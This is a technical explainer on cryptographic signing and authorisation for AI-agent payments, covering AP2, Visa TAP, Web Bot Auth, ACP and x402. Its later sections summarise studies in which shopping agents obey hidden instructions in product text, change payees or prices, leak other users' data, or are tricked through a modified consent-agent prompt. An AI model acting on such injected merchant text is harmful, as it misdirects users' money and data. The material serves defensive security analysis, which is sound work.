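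An HTTP signature protects one HTTP message. If the payment tool server receives an MCP call and writes a new request to the bank in the bank's own format, the old signature doesn't match the new request. JSON Web Signature (JWS) works better here because it signs a piece of data instead of a web request. A JWS has three parts: a header that names the algorithm and usually the key, the payload, and the signature over both. The payload travels in encoded form exactly as the company signed it, so neither side has to rebuild a canonical form. The tool server can pass the whole object to the bank inside a different message.

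JWS covers only what is inside the object. Backman and colleagues point out that an application using it with HTTP has to copy information from the request into the payload, then check that the copies match. A `create_payment` call might carry the supplier's IBAN in a JWS and also in an ordinary `iban` argument. If the server verifies the signed IBAN but pays the one in the ordinary argument, it has the same flaw as the bank with duplicate fields. Leaving out the ordinary argument is safer.

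With either format, the server should accept only a preset algorithm for each key. Some algorithms use a shared secret instead of a key pair. If the server uses whatever algorithm the message specifies, it might treat the company's public key as that secret, and anyone who knows the public key could then forge a signature the server accepts. Shared secrets are a poor choice for payments anyway, because anyone who can check a signature can also forge one.

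### Signing MCP messages

MCP doesn't seem to have a standard way to sign tool calls as of December 2026. The closest proposals sign records about the calls instead. *Acta Signed Receipts*, an individual IETF draft from March 2026, defines a signed receipt for the outcome of a policy check on a tool call. In its example, the policy blocks an agent from deleting a database. *Mandate Evidence Specification v1*, still a draft in January, defines signed evidence that a user authorised a call. These records can help an investigator, but neither proposal signs the MCP message that carries the IBAN.

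A company that controls both the agent's program and the payment server doesn't have to wait for a standard. It can sign the HTTP request that carries the tool call, including the body digest, or define a tool whose main argument is a JWS. In the second option, the model proposes the payment, and ordinary program code obtains the signature and inserts it before sending the call. This also works for tool servers on the agent's own machine, which may not use HTTP. A company that uses an outside payment provider is limited to what the provider is willing to verify.

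### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth lets websites recognise agents and other automated visitors by their signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a September working-group draft that may still change, sets out its rules. The agent has to sign either the site's name or the full address of the page. It also signs the Signature-Agent header, which contains a web address for its public keys, and adds a creation time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.

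When the laptop seller receives such a request, it reads the address in Signature-Agent, downloads the list of public keys published there, selects the right one and checks the signature. It can store the list for later requests. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key matching one of those public keys signed the covered parts, but not who runs the agent or whether anybody authorised the order.

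The required fields don't cover the order or the delivery address. Meunier and Major state that a signature that covers only the site's name is valid for requests to any page on that site, with any method or body, until it expires. They recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and don't require a nonce. A gateway that decrypts the agent's traffic could copy the signature from a request for a product page in the morning and attach it to an order in the afternoon. The order would still need whatever login the seller requires.

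Meunier and Major did not require the signature to cover the request body because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a compulsory digest would force every agent to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. This is reasonable for a crawler, but an agent placing an order should also sign the method, the path, the Content-Digest header and a nonce, and the seller should reject orders whose signature omits any of these. The draft allows these measures but leaves them to the agent and the seller.

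### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from other bots. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures and Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how it works with Cloudflare, which checks signatures for merchants. Agents register with Visa, which hosts a directory of their public keys. Mastercard has a similar scheme, Agent Pay, with its own directory. The merchant therefore relies on a card network to vouch for the agent's key, whereas in plain Web Bot Auth the agent supplies the address where its key can be found.

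In Lohe and Allen's example request, the signature covers the site's name and the path and is valid for one hour. The request also includes a nonce, which the protocol requires, and Cloudflare rejects a nonce the agent has used recently. A tag shows the merchant whether the agent is browsing or paying. None of the seven checks Lohe and Allen list compares the request body with a digest.

Payment requests can contain further signatures. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* describes two objects in the request body, one identifying the consumer and one containing the payment details, each signed separately with the agent's key. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* tells merchants to test that they check the payment object's signature, its nonce and a hash of the payment credential. But Legal Context Protocol warns that an attacker could silently replace anything added to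 the body without its own signature. This could happen to the list of laptops and the warehouse address unless they are inside a signed object or the HTTP signature covers a digest of the whole body.

According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), each request is locked to the merchant's site and the exact page, which helps against an attacker who wants to reuse it at another shop. The lock doesn't protect the delivery address, because orders with different delivery addresses go to the same checkout page. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a request that passes the check as "authentic, unaltered", but this is true only of the parts that the signature covers.

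The protocol also gives a real example of two programs forming different signature bases. Agents can send customer identifiers in the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. HTTP Message Signatures excludes the query string from the path, but TAPKit's *Trusted Agent Protocol · Cloudflare Workers*, which advertises software for checking these signatures, reports that Visa includes it. If the agent follows Visa and the merchant follows the standard, valid requests fail verification. If both follow the standard and sign only the site and the path, verification works but a relay can change the identifiers.

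If a merchant uses Cloudflare, Cloudflare checks the signature and then forwards the request, so any program between Cloudflare and the merchant's order system could still change the request. The order system can repeat the check if it receives the original headers.

### Who holds the signing key

The signing key should be out of the agent's reach, for the same reason as a DPoP key. Lohe and Allen's sample code loads the private key from a setting into the program that acts as the agent. This keeps the example short, but it is a bad model for a system that pays EUR 48,200 invoices.

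| Arrangement | What an attacker in control of the agent can do | What the attacker can do after the company shuts the agent down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key in a file or setting that the agent can read | Copy the key and sign any payment | Keep signing until every recipient rejects the key |
| Hardware key that signs whatever it receives | Get a signature on any payment, but not copy the key | Use signatures already obtained, until they expire |
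| Separate signing service with its own rules | Get signatures only on payments that the rules allow | Use signatures already obtained, until they expire |
| Short-lived key that the agent can read | Copy the key and sign any payment | Keep signing until the key expires |

Hardware is the best protection against copying of the signing key, but a hardware module normally signs a hash, which doesn't show whose IBAN is in the payment. A compromised agent can therefore obtain a valid signature on a payment to the attacker.

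A separate signing service can prevent this if it receives the fields and builds the canonical form itself. Before signing, it checks the IBAN against a supplier record that the agent can't edit, and the amount against a limit. It should also choose the nonce and the expiry time. If the agent chose them, an attacker might collect signatures that remain valid for a year. The service needs its own machine, or at least its own user account, and can also keep its key in hardware.

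Short-lived keys are useful when many agents need keys or when one has to sign very quickly. A well-protected main key signs a statement that a temporary key is valid for, say, an hour. Meunier and Major mentioned this arrangement in their August draft, although Web Bot Auth doesn't define it. Pauly (2026) had asked an IETF working group in February whether to adopt a Signature-Key header that includes a form of this delegation. An hour is still long enough to send a lot of money, so the recipient should also enforce a payment limit for each temporary key.

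The company also needs a way to cancel a stolen key. Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism. The agent's operator can remove the key from its directory, but a merchant may continue to accept it until the merchant's stored copy expires. The draft's example directory allows merchants to store a copy for a day. For payments, the company should agree with its bank on a contact who can block a key immediately.

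### What happens before the company signs

A signature proves that the data hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the data was correct to begin with. If a forged invoice, a hidden instruction or an API router has already supplied the attacker's IBAN, the company signs that IBAN, every relay delivers it unchanged, and the signature passes the bank's check.

The same limit applies to more elaborate signed records. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents, calls the signed mandates in AP2 and similar protocols strong evidence for the facts they contain, but not evidence that the basket matched the person's request. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) notes that a mandate's signature can also fail to cover the context the agent used to build it. A crypto wallet's signature doesn't show that the purchase was right either.

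The company can shorten the unprotected part of the route by having the data signed earlier. If the supplier signed invoice 4417 in its accounting system, a thief with access to its mailbox couldn't change the IBAN unnoticed. If the model provider signed its reply, a router couldn't alter it unnoticed either. Each signature protects the data only from the moment of signing, so somebody still has to enter the correct IBAN.

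The table applies if certificate checks work, the company signs every field listed earlier (including the delivery address, except where stated), and the bank or seller verifies the signature before acting. A "relay" is any service that decrypts the message after the company signs it.

| Attack | TLS alone | Signing alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone on the network reads the payment | Prevented | Not prevented | Prevented |
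| Someone on the network changes the IBAN | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A relay changes the IBAN | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| A relay sends the payment twice | Not detected | Rejected because of the nonce | Rejected because of the nonce |
| A relay delivers the payment a day late | Not detected | Rejected because of the expiry time | Rejected because of the expiry time |
| A relay changes a delivery address that the company left unsigned | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
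| A relay falsifies the bank's confirmation | Not detected | Detected only if the bank signs its reply | Detected only if the bank signs its reply |
| An impostor poses as the payment server | Prevented by the certificate check | The impostor can read the payment but not change it unnoticed | Prevented by the certificate check |
| A relay discards the payment | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented, though no money goes to the attacker |
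| A thief copies the signing key and submits a payment | No signing key to steal | Not detected | Not detected, unless the thief lacks another credential that the server requires |
| A forged invoice, a hidden instruction or a router supplies the wrong IBAN before signing | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

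## Tying the signature to the purchase the user approved

An agent that has read a forged invoice can sign the wrong payment with a genuine key. One way to limit the damage is to have the user also sign the purchase, or a set of limits on later purchases, on a screen the agent doesn't control. The companies that handle the money then check each payment against what the user signed. Google's AP2 is the fullest published design of this kind. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases the agent completes while the user is away.

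### Five roles and one shared hash

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles, and one company can hold several of them.

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant signs the final basket and completes the order.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment authorisation and releases a payment credential for that purchase.
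- The merchant payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this basket and moves the money.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves the purchase. It must not use a language model.

Whatever the role, the checks themselves have to run in ordinary program code.

When the basket is final, the merchant signs it. Call this signed checkout C and its hash h = H(C). The user then authorises two mandates:

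- The Checkout Mandate contains C and h. It shows the merchant that the user authorised this basket.
- The Payment Mandate contains h, the payee, the amount and the means of payment. It shows the credential provider and the payment processor that the user authorised paying for this basket.

If someone changes the basket by even one laptop or one cent, its hash no longer matches either mandate. The credential provider receives only the hash, so it doesn't need to learn what the company bought. The provider could still hash likely baskets until one matched, so AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires unpredictable data in either the merchant's signature or the checkout.

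### The laptop order with the user present

1. The agent asks the seller for 40 laptops, and the seller returns the signed checkout C.
2. The agent gets a list of payment methods from the credential provider and picks one.
3. The agent writes the contents of both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the company's buyer. After the buyer approves, it has the mandates signed with the buyer's key or with the key of a provider that the seller trusts.
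5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment credential.
6. The agent sends the Checkout Mandate and the credential to the seller. The seller compares h with the hash of the checkout it last signed, then has its processor take the payment.
7. The seller and the processor return receipts. Each contains the hash of the mandate it answers, so a later investigator can match them.

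AP2 notes that an ordinary web checkout can often replace this flow, because the buyer approves the final basket. A company that orders laptops twice a year may find it easier to let the agent fill the basket and have a person check out on the seller's site.

### The laptop order while the user is away

When the user is not present to approve the final basket, the agent signs it within limits the user signed earlier. AP2 calls the user's limits open mandates and the agent's signed purchase closed mandates.

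1. The agent proposes limits, and the buyer approves them on the trusted surface. They might allow one seller, 40 units of one model and at most EUR 40,000. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key.
2. The buyer leaves.
3. The agent fills the basket and gets the signed checkout C from the seller.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. Each contains a hash that ties it to its open mandate.
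5. The seller and the credential provider each receive the relevant open and closed mandates. They check the signatures and test the purchase against every limit.

The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, and its sample open mandates last one hour.

Payment limits can cover the amount, payees, payment method, date and total over repeated purchases. Programs can misread the unit of an amount. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but an example on the same page has a maximum of 100.50. A program written from that example could read a limit of 5000 as $5,000 instead of $50.

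### Which check stops which change

| Change | What reveals or prevents it | Who has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone swaps the basket after approval | The hash in the Checkout Mandate doesn't match the latest signed checkout | Merchant |
| A thief uses the Payment Mandate for another basket | The hash in the Payment Mandate doesn't match that basket | Payment processor |
| Someone raises the amount after signing | The signature on the Payment Mandate fails | Credential provider and payment processor |
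| The agent signs an amount above the user's limit | The amount is outside the signed range | Credential provider |
| A thief copies an open mandate | The thief lacks the agent's private key | Merchant and credential provider |
| The agent uses one open mandate for two purchases | The agent must wait until the merchant or processor rejects the first | The agent; other parties may also check |

The protection in the last row is weak. AP2 makes the part of the agent that contains the language model responsible for not signing overlapping purchases, although the same page treats every language model as a potential attacker. The wording may be a slip, since the page also requires the agent's operator to protect the rejection receipts from the model. But credential providers, card networks and processors are not required to reject overlapping mandates, only permitted to. The company should ask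 its credential provider whether it rejects them.

### Whether the signature covers the delivery address

AP2 alone doesn't settle this, because its *Checkout Mandate* leaves the contents of the signed checkout to the shopping protocol. AP2's sample checkout lists the product, the price and "Standard Shipping", but no address.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), with which AP2 is designed to work, does have a place for the address. UCP's *Fulfillment Extension* puts it in an optional `fulfillment` field of the checkout. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the merchant signs the whole checkout except the field reserved for AP2's own data. If a relay replaces the company's warehouse with a rented garage, the merchant's signature fails and the hash changes. So the address is inside the signed checkout if the seller uses both extensions and fills in the field. An attacker can still redirect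 the laptops in some cases:

- The checkout may identify a saved address without spelling it out. UCP's format requires an identifier for the destination, but the street and town are optional. Whoever can edit the saved address can then redirect the delivery without changing anything the buyer signed.
- The seller's last comparison may miss the address. UCP tells the seller to compare the signed checkout with the current order, but names only the order's identifier, totals and items. An attacker who changes the address in the seller's system after approval passes that comparison if shipping costs the same. AP2's rule about the latest signed checkout catches the change, provided the seller applies it.
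- With the user away, AP2 has no limit for addresses. The open Checkout Mandate can restrict only the merchants and the items. A compromised agent can put the garage in the basket from the start, and every check passes.

AP2 lets implementers define new kinds of limits, but an address limit works only if the seller's software can evaluate it. Until the seller supports one, the company should have a person approve orders for physical goods, or get the seller to agree to ship only to addresses already on the account.

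### Five kinds of deployment and 48 threats

AP2 doesn't prescribe how agents connect to each other and to their tools, so the same mandates can be safe in one system and exposed in another. In their August 2026 analysis of version 0.2, Aviv and colleagues distinguished five arrangements:

- one agent on each side and no MCP servers, as in Google's samples
- one agent on each side, with a separate MCP server for each
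- a team of agents on each side
- a marketplace that stands in front of many sellers
- an MCP server that both sides share

Each of the 48 threats gets a separate score for every arrangement in which it applies. The score is the average of a standard measure of software severity and a measure of how much the attack depends on agent behaviour, both out of 10, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations. Poisoning what the agent reads before signing scores 0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 = 7.2, just above the 7.0 threshold for a high rating. Replaying a mandate scores 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with a team, which can submit the same authorisation several times at once.

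One person assigned the original scores. Eight others then rated a sample, and their answers led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases. This shows the method is repeatable, but not that it ranks threats in the order a company should deal with them. Theft of a signing key isn't among the eight high-rated threats, probably because half the score depends on agent behaviour and a stolen key works without any agent.

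Aviv and colleagues set up all five arrangements on their testbed and demonstrated the eight high-rated threats in five attacks. Besides role confusion and the look-alike protocol address, they showed how one merchant could steal payment credentials meant for another. Their credential provider served several merchants and stored all its approvals together, without recording which merchant each belonged to. The attacker collected transaction references during its own checkouts and sent them back to the provider, which returned a credential belonging to a rival's customer. The provider can prevent this by storing the merchant's identity with each approval and checking that it matches the caller's.

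Another attack used the Payment Mandate's optional risk data. A fraudster with a stolen card ran their own shopping agent, which reported a low risk score and claimed that the cardholder had already passed an extra security check. The credential provider and the processor accepted this data and skipped the one-time code. According to AP2, the trusted surface collects the risk data, but in Google's reference code the agent could write it. The remedy is to accept risk data only if an authorised source has signed it.

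### A $50 camera and an $80 authorisation

A company that sets spending limits can learn the most from the camera attack, out of the five, because the screen shows the bad limits and the user still approves them.

A user asks a shopping agent to buy one camera for no more than $50, then plans to leave. The shopping agent is a team of agents. One of them, the consent agent, compares the proposed limits with the request and is supposed to raise an alarm if the amount is too high or a restriction is missing.

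1. A software update changes the consent agent's prompt. It now accepts a deviation if the surrounding information seems to justify it.
2. A malicious merchant writes in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's MCP tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 and no payee.
4. The shopping agent turns this into an open Payment Mandate with a maximum of $80. Because the tool supplied no payee, the mandate has no restriction on who may receive the money.
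5. The consent agent reads the merchant's explanation and raises no alarm.
6. The trusted surface describes a camera expected to cost $50, and presents the $80 ceiling and the open payee as room for checkout costs. The user approves.
7. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera. The agent signs the closed mandates, and every check passes.

The attack needs both the changed prompt and the merchant's false information. The merchant can take advantage of an update that has already happened and doesn't have to cause one.

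Aviv and colleagues propose a fix for each part. The operator treats prompts as versioned software, and a fixed rule outside the model decides when to raise an alarm. The agent can report what a merchant writes about fees, but that text can never raise a limit or remove a restriction. Ordinary code converts tool results into mandate fields. The trusted surface shows the exact maximum and clearly indicates when the mandate allows any payee. It rejects a mandate if the maximum exceeds the user's limit, or if the payee restriction is missing and the user didn't explicitly accept that.

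The last rule works only if the trusted surface has the correct limit of $50. If the shopping agent supplies the limit, a compromised agent can report $80 instead. The user should therefore enter the limit directly on the trusted surface, or a company should store it in a purchasing policy that the agent can't edit.

### What version 0.2 fixed

Two earlier studies attacked version 0.1. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all 10 trials. Without the instruction, it never ranked that product first. In another test, a malicious user tried to persuade the agent to reveal other customers' data. This worked in 2 of 10 trials, and in 3 more the agent partly attempted to reveal the data. The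 signatures remained valid throughout.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied what happens after signing. Agents often retry failed requests and run tasks in parallel, so a seller may receive the same mandate twice without any attacker. A thief might also find a mandate in a log and use it elsewhere. Lan and colleagues proposed a verifier that accepts each nonce once and recomputes a hash of the setting in which the mandate is used:

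H(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

Here ‖ joins the values. If the result differs from the hash in the signed mandate, the verifier rejects the request. In simulations, this stopped every replayed or redirected mandate and took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. A basic verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none, which was inevitable because it had no way to detect either attack. The more useful finding is that each of the two added checks stops attacks that the other misses.

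Version 0.2 deals with redirected mandates by tying the payment to one merchant-signed checkout. Its sample closed mandates also include a nonce and name the intended recipient. Its protection against replay is less complete because rejecting overlapping purchases under one open mandate remains optional.

AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and relies on the signed limits to cap the loss. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested this on Google's sample code for version 0.2, using low-cost Gemini models.

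| What the merchant's text does | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Tells the agent to look up another user's payment methods | 90% of 50 trials |
| Tells the agent to add an item, raise a price or change the payee | 56% of 50 trials |
| Claims that the cheaper product is unavailable and a dearer one replaces it | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The lookup attack had a 32% success rate at first, and the researchers reworded the attacks until they worked well, so these rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve. The lookup happens before any mandate exists, so no signed limit can prevent it. The credential provider has to check that the account belongs to the logged-in user.

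The false claim about stock is the hardest to filter because it contains no instruction. It worked at least 23.3% of the time on each of the 17 Google models tested, but only 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read such a claim on a web page, each of the two most effective wordings changed its recommendation in all 12 of its trials.

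Signed limits did help where the agent used them. The sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits, and AP2's software doesn't treat a missing limit as a violation. The sample agent for purchases with the user absent sets a list of payees and a maximum amount. When Louck and colleagues applied those two limits to attacks that had already succeeded, the limits blocked all 634 redirected payments and all 534 raised prices, but let through all 597 unwanted extra items because the total hadn't changed. A company can catch those items with AP2's limit on items.

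Louck and colleagues also suggest asking the user whenever the agent picks a more expensive product than necessary and the user has set no budget. This flagged all 68 manipulated choices they tried. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases, all without a stated budget, so users can avoid most of these interruptions by setting a budget.

### Limits enforced by a payment token

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, published in September 2025, takes a simpler approach. Stripe says the protocol's checkout sessions hold the buyer's details, the items and the shipping information. To pay, the agent's platform obtains a token that works for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The payment provider enforces these limits when the merchant tries to charge the token.

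Mastercard's Verifiable Intent creates a record of what the user authorised. Louck and colleagues describe it as proof after the event, which helps settle a dispute but doesn't stop the payment.

| Scheme | Who enforces merchant and amount | Who enforces expiry | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP2, user present | The user on the approval screen, then the credential provider and processor | The parties that verify the mandates, if these have an expiry time | Before the payment |
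| AP2, user away | The merchant and credential provider, against the signed limits | The same parties | Before the payment |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | The payment provider | The payment provider | When the merchant charges the token |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Whoever examines the record | Whoever examines the record | In a dispute |

A scoped token depends less on the user's attention, and a thief can't spend a stolen one at another shop. But it doesn't prove what the user approved. If a compromised agent sends the laptops to a garage at the agreed price, the payment still matches the token's merchant, amount and expiry time. A company that uses Mastercard's scheme should ask whether its card issuer also rejects payments outside the recorded limits, because a record alone doesn't stop a payment, and the company would have to recover the money afterwards.

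### Machine-checked proofs

*A2ABreak* searched a model of the A2A specification for attacks. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published this kind of analysis for the whole of AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol or Mastercard's scheme.

Louck and colleagues checked one addition of their own, a token that replaces the vulnerable lookup of payment methods. Using TLC, a program that explores every state a model can reach, they confirmed that the agent and merchant never see the user's account identifier, that only the named merchant can redeem the token, that the basket must match, and that nobody can use a nonce twice. These results assume an honest credential provider and don't cover the rest of AP2.

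A proof of the full protocol would help find contradictions, such as the one UCP points out in version 0.2, where two pages give different rules for which signature methods a merchant may use. But Aviv and colleagues warn that a model of the signed records alone would miss most of what they found. In the camera attack, for example, every signature and limit works as specified, and the error enters before the user signs.

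### What the approval screen has to show

AP2's guarantee depends on the user seeing exactly the fields that the key signs. This is its weakest assumption, because the merchant and the bank can verify the signature but not what was on the screen. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* lists a wallet, a card issuer's app, a phone's operating system and a browser as possible trusted surfaces. Excluding language models from these surfaces removes prompt injection, but ordinary software can still display the wrong thing.

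Aviv and colleagues list several ways a signature can fail to match the purchase the user meant to approve. The screen might show a summary that differs from the signed fields, or the agent might change the basket between review and signing. Malicious software can show a harmless purchase while the user's click approves a different one. The agent can also fill in a missing limit without asking, so the user unknowingly approves the agent's choice.

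The signature's security also depends on who holds the key. UCP lets the user's wallet sign with a key tied to the user's payment credential. The platform that runs the shopping service can instead sign with a key on its own server, in which case the merchant trusts that the platform asked the user. An attacker who controls that server can produce valid approvals without showing anyone an approval screen.

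UCP's signing rule creates another trap. The signature covers every field in the checkout, including fields that the screen's software doesn't recognise. A screen designed for items and totals could have the buyer sign a delivery address that it never displayed. A safer screen would work like this:

1. It takes the checkout as the merchant signed it, not the agent's description, and verifies the merchant's signature.
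2. It shows the seller, items, total and full delivery address from that checkout. For purchases with the user away, it shows every limit and writes "any payee" or "any address" where there is none.
3. It refuses to continue if the checkout contains a field that could affect the money or the delivery and that it can't display.
4. It computes the hash itself and signs the same data that it displayed.

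People can still approve a bad purchase even when the approval screen is perfect, as the user does in the camera example. None of these studies tested approval screens on people, so they don't show how often a buyer would notice a wrong address in a list of 20 fields. A company can rely less on careful reading by having ordinary code compare the address and seller with its records and show the buyer any difference in large type.

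AP2 identifies a payee by an identifier, a name and an optional website, but not by a bank account. For invoice 4417, the screen could show the right supplier and amount while the transfer goes to a stranger's IBAN. To prevent this, the company would need the IBAN in the merchant-signed checkout and on the screen, and the buyer would need something reliable to compare it with.

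## What a signature enforces in stablecoin payments

Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. When someone pays with them, a token contract, a program on a blockchain that records who owns how many tokens, checks the payer's signature and moves the money. There is no bank in the middle to refuse a payment that breaks the payer's limits, and no chargeback if the money goes to the wrong account.

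Coinbase introduced x402, the most heavily used protocol for agents that pay in stablecoins, in May 2025. Its name comes from the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, cite figures showing that it had handled more than 150 million transactions worth just over $40 million in total, an average of about 27 cents each. Most buyers are paying for a single piece of data. A laptop order would be an unusual use of x402, but it shows more clearly what the signature protects.

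### From the quote to the payment

Suppose the laptop seller accepts USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle, and asks 40,000 USDC for the 40 laptops. The flow in the x402 specification would then look like this:

1. The agent requests the order from the seller's server. The server replies with status 402 and a quote, which contains the network, the token, the amount, the receiving address, the web address of the order and a time limit.
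2. The agent's wallet, the program that holds its blockchain key, signs a token transfer.
3. The agent repeats its request with the signed transfer in a header.
4. The server sends the quote and the signed transfer to a facilitator, a third party that checks the signature, the balance and the terms.
5. The server prepares the order.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the token contract and pays the network's fee, known as gas.
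7. The server confirms the order to the agent.

In x402's usual scheme, the wallet signs six fields:

σ = Sign(sk, (from, to, value, validAfter, validBefore, nonce))

The token contract pays if the signature is valid, the payment is within its allowed time and the nonce is unused. The quote included the order's web address, but the signature doesn't cover it.

### A changed receiving address

An attacker who controls a gateway that decrypts the agent's traffic can replace the seller's receiving address in the quote with their own. The agent then signs a transfer of 40,000 USDC to the attacker. The seller's facilitator should reject this payment because its recipient differs from the one in the seller's original quote, but the attacker can copy the signed transfer as it passes through the gateway and submit it directly to the token contract.

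With small purchases, the attacker could also hide the theft. They could raise the price of a report from one cent to a dollar, collect the dollar, pay the seller one cent from their own wallet and pass the report on to the agent.

The current protection is an optional extension. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes it mainly as evidence for audits and disputes. The seller's server signs an offer that lists the resource's web address, the network, the amount, the receiving address and an expiry time (five minutes away by default). An agent can check this offer before it pays, but, as with signed agent cards, it should reject quotes without a signed offer and compare the key with one the company has stored. In one of the extension's two formats, the client fetches the key from a file on the seller's domain, and a gateway that decrypts this connection can replace that file too. In the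 other, the client recovers a wallet address from the signature, and any wallet can produce a valid signature. The client also has to pay the address in the signed offer, not the one in the unsigned quote next to it.

The offer covers the delivery address only if the seller includes it in the order's URL or sets it for that URL beforehand. The extension's receipts help less against a diverted payment because they name the payer and the resource but not the recipient or the amount. They also omit the blockchain transaction's identifier unless the seller chooses to include it.

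A signed offer also doesn't help an agent that has picked a dishonest seller. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) added one listing with a carefully written description to a copy of an x402 service directory. Three language models chose it in 68.8% to 71.8% of decisions. A company can avoid such listings by paying only sellers on its own list.

### What the token contract checks

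Even with the right receiving address, the signature may allow more than the user approved. *Signed but Unbound*, from November 2026, calls the difference the authority gap. Let A be the set of everything that the user's mandate allows to happen on the blockchain, and S the set of everything that someone holding the signature can make happen there. The authority gap is

S \ A

which means everything in S that isn't in A. If the gap is empty, the signature enforces the mandate exactly. An AP2 mandate can name the order and the facilitator, but the token contract never reads the mandate. It enforces only the fields that the wallet signed.

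A token allowance can match the amount in a mandate without enforcing all of its terms. Suppose the mandate allows one payment of ten tokens, and the wallet approves an allowance of ten. The holder of the allowance can take five tokens twice. Neither transfer exceeds the limit and the total is right, but the user approved only one payment.

The study compares 12 ways to authorise a payment, including these:

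- EIP-3009 is the standard behind x402's usual scheme. It has a transfer variant that anyone can submit and a receive variant that only the recipient can submit.
- Permit2, a contract from the trading platform Uniswap, needs a standing allowance from the user, usually an unlimited one. The user then signs individual payments out of it.
- The Commerce Payments Protocol (CPP) is Coinbase's system for payments that may need a refund or a waiting period.
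- MandateLock is the researchers' own remedy.

In the table, "yes" means that the contracts reject a payment that departs from the mandate in that respect.

| Authorisation | Payee | Amount | Submitter | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EIP-3009 transfer (x402's usual scheme) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same, with the order's terms hashed into the nonce | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EIP-3009 receive | Yes | Yes | Yes, the seller | No |
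| Permit2, plain transfer | No | Yes | Yes, the facilitator | No |
| Permit2 with the seller's address added to the signature | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unlimited token allowance | No | No | Yes, the approved spender | No |
| CPP | Yes | Yes | Yes, the facilitator | Yes |
| MandateLock | Yes | Yes | Yes, the facilitator | Yes |

The researchers derived these results from the specifications, then tested them on local copies of the contracts' code. All 31,800 trials matched the predictions. Since the outcome never varied within a test, the trials amount to 106 separate checks, each repeated 300 times. The researchers wrote both the predictions and the attacks, but the tests used only balances and logs, which leaves little room for a favourable interpretation.

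### What an interceptor can still do

In x402's usual scheme, an interceptor who copies the signed transfer can't change the payee or the amount, so the 40,000 USDC can only go to the seller. The interceptor can still interfere with the purchase, for example by submitting the transfer before the facilitator does.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a test network for Base, Coinbase's blockchain. They took the payment header from a request to a live test service and submitted the transfer themselves. The token contract charged the payer and recorded the nonce. When the service tried to collect the same payment, the contract rejected the transfer, and the service returned status 402 to the payer again, so the payer had paid but received nothing.

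This attack costs about a cent in gas and earns the attacker nothing directly. But an agent that treats the second 402 as a failed payment may sign another transfer and pay 80,000 USDC for 40 laptops. The same can happen without an attacker. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a facilitator may time out and report a failure while the transfer is still pending. The agent's program should therefore look up the nonce on the blockchain before signing again. If the contract has already used it, the company can show the seller the transfer and ask for the order. If not, the program can cancel the authorisation, but only if the cancellation reaches the blockchain before the payment.

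An interceptor can also withhold the transfer until the agent has paid again and then submit it, as a relay can with a signed bank instruction.

The third possibility is the most serious for deliveries, because the interceptor can use the payment for a different order. Suppose they open their own order with the same seller, also for 40 laptops at 40,000 USDC, but for delivery to a rented garage. They attach the company's signed transfer to this order. No signed field has changed and the money goes to the right account, so a seller that checks only the payee and the amount ships the laptops the company paid for to the garage.

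Ling and colleagues call the missing protection context binding. It is one of five rules that they say a correct x402 system has to follow:

- Payment integrity: the seller delivers only if a confirmed transfer from the buyer to the seller exists.
- Value consistency: the transfer covers the price.
- Context binding: the payment works only for the resource the buyer meant to pay for.
- Authorisation uniqueness: each payment buys one thing, however many requests carry it.
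- Execution conservation: the seller starts expensive work only after the money has arrived or is locked.

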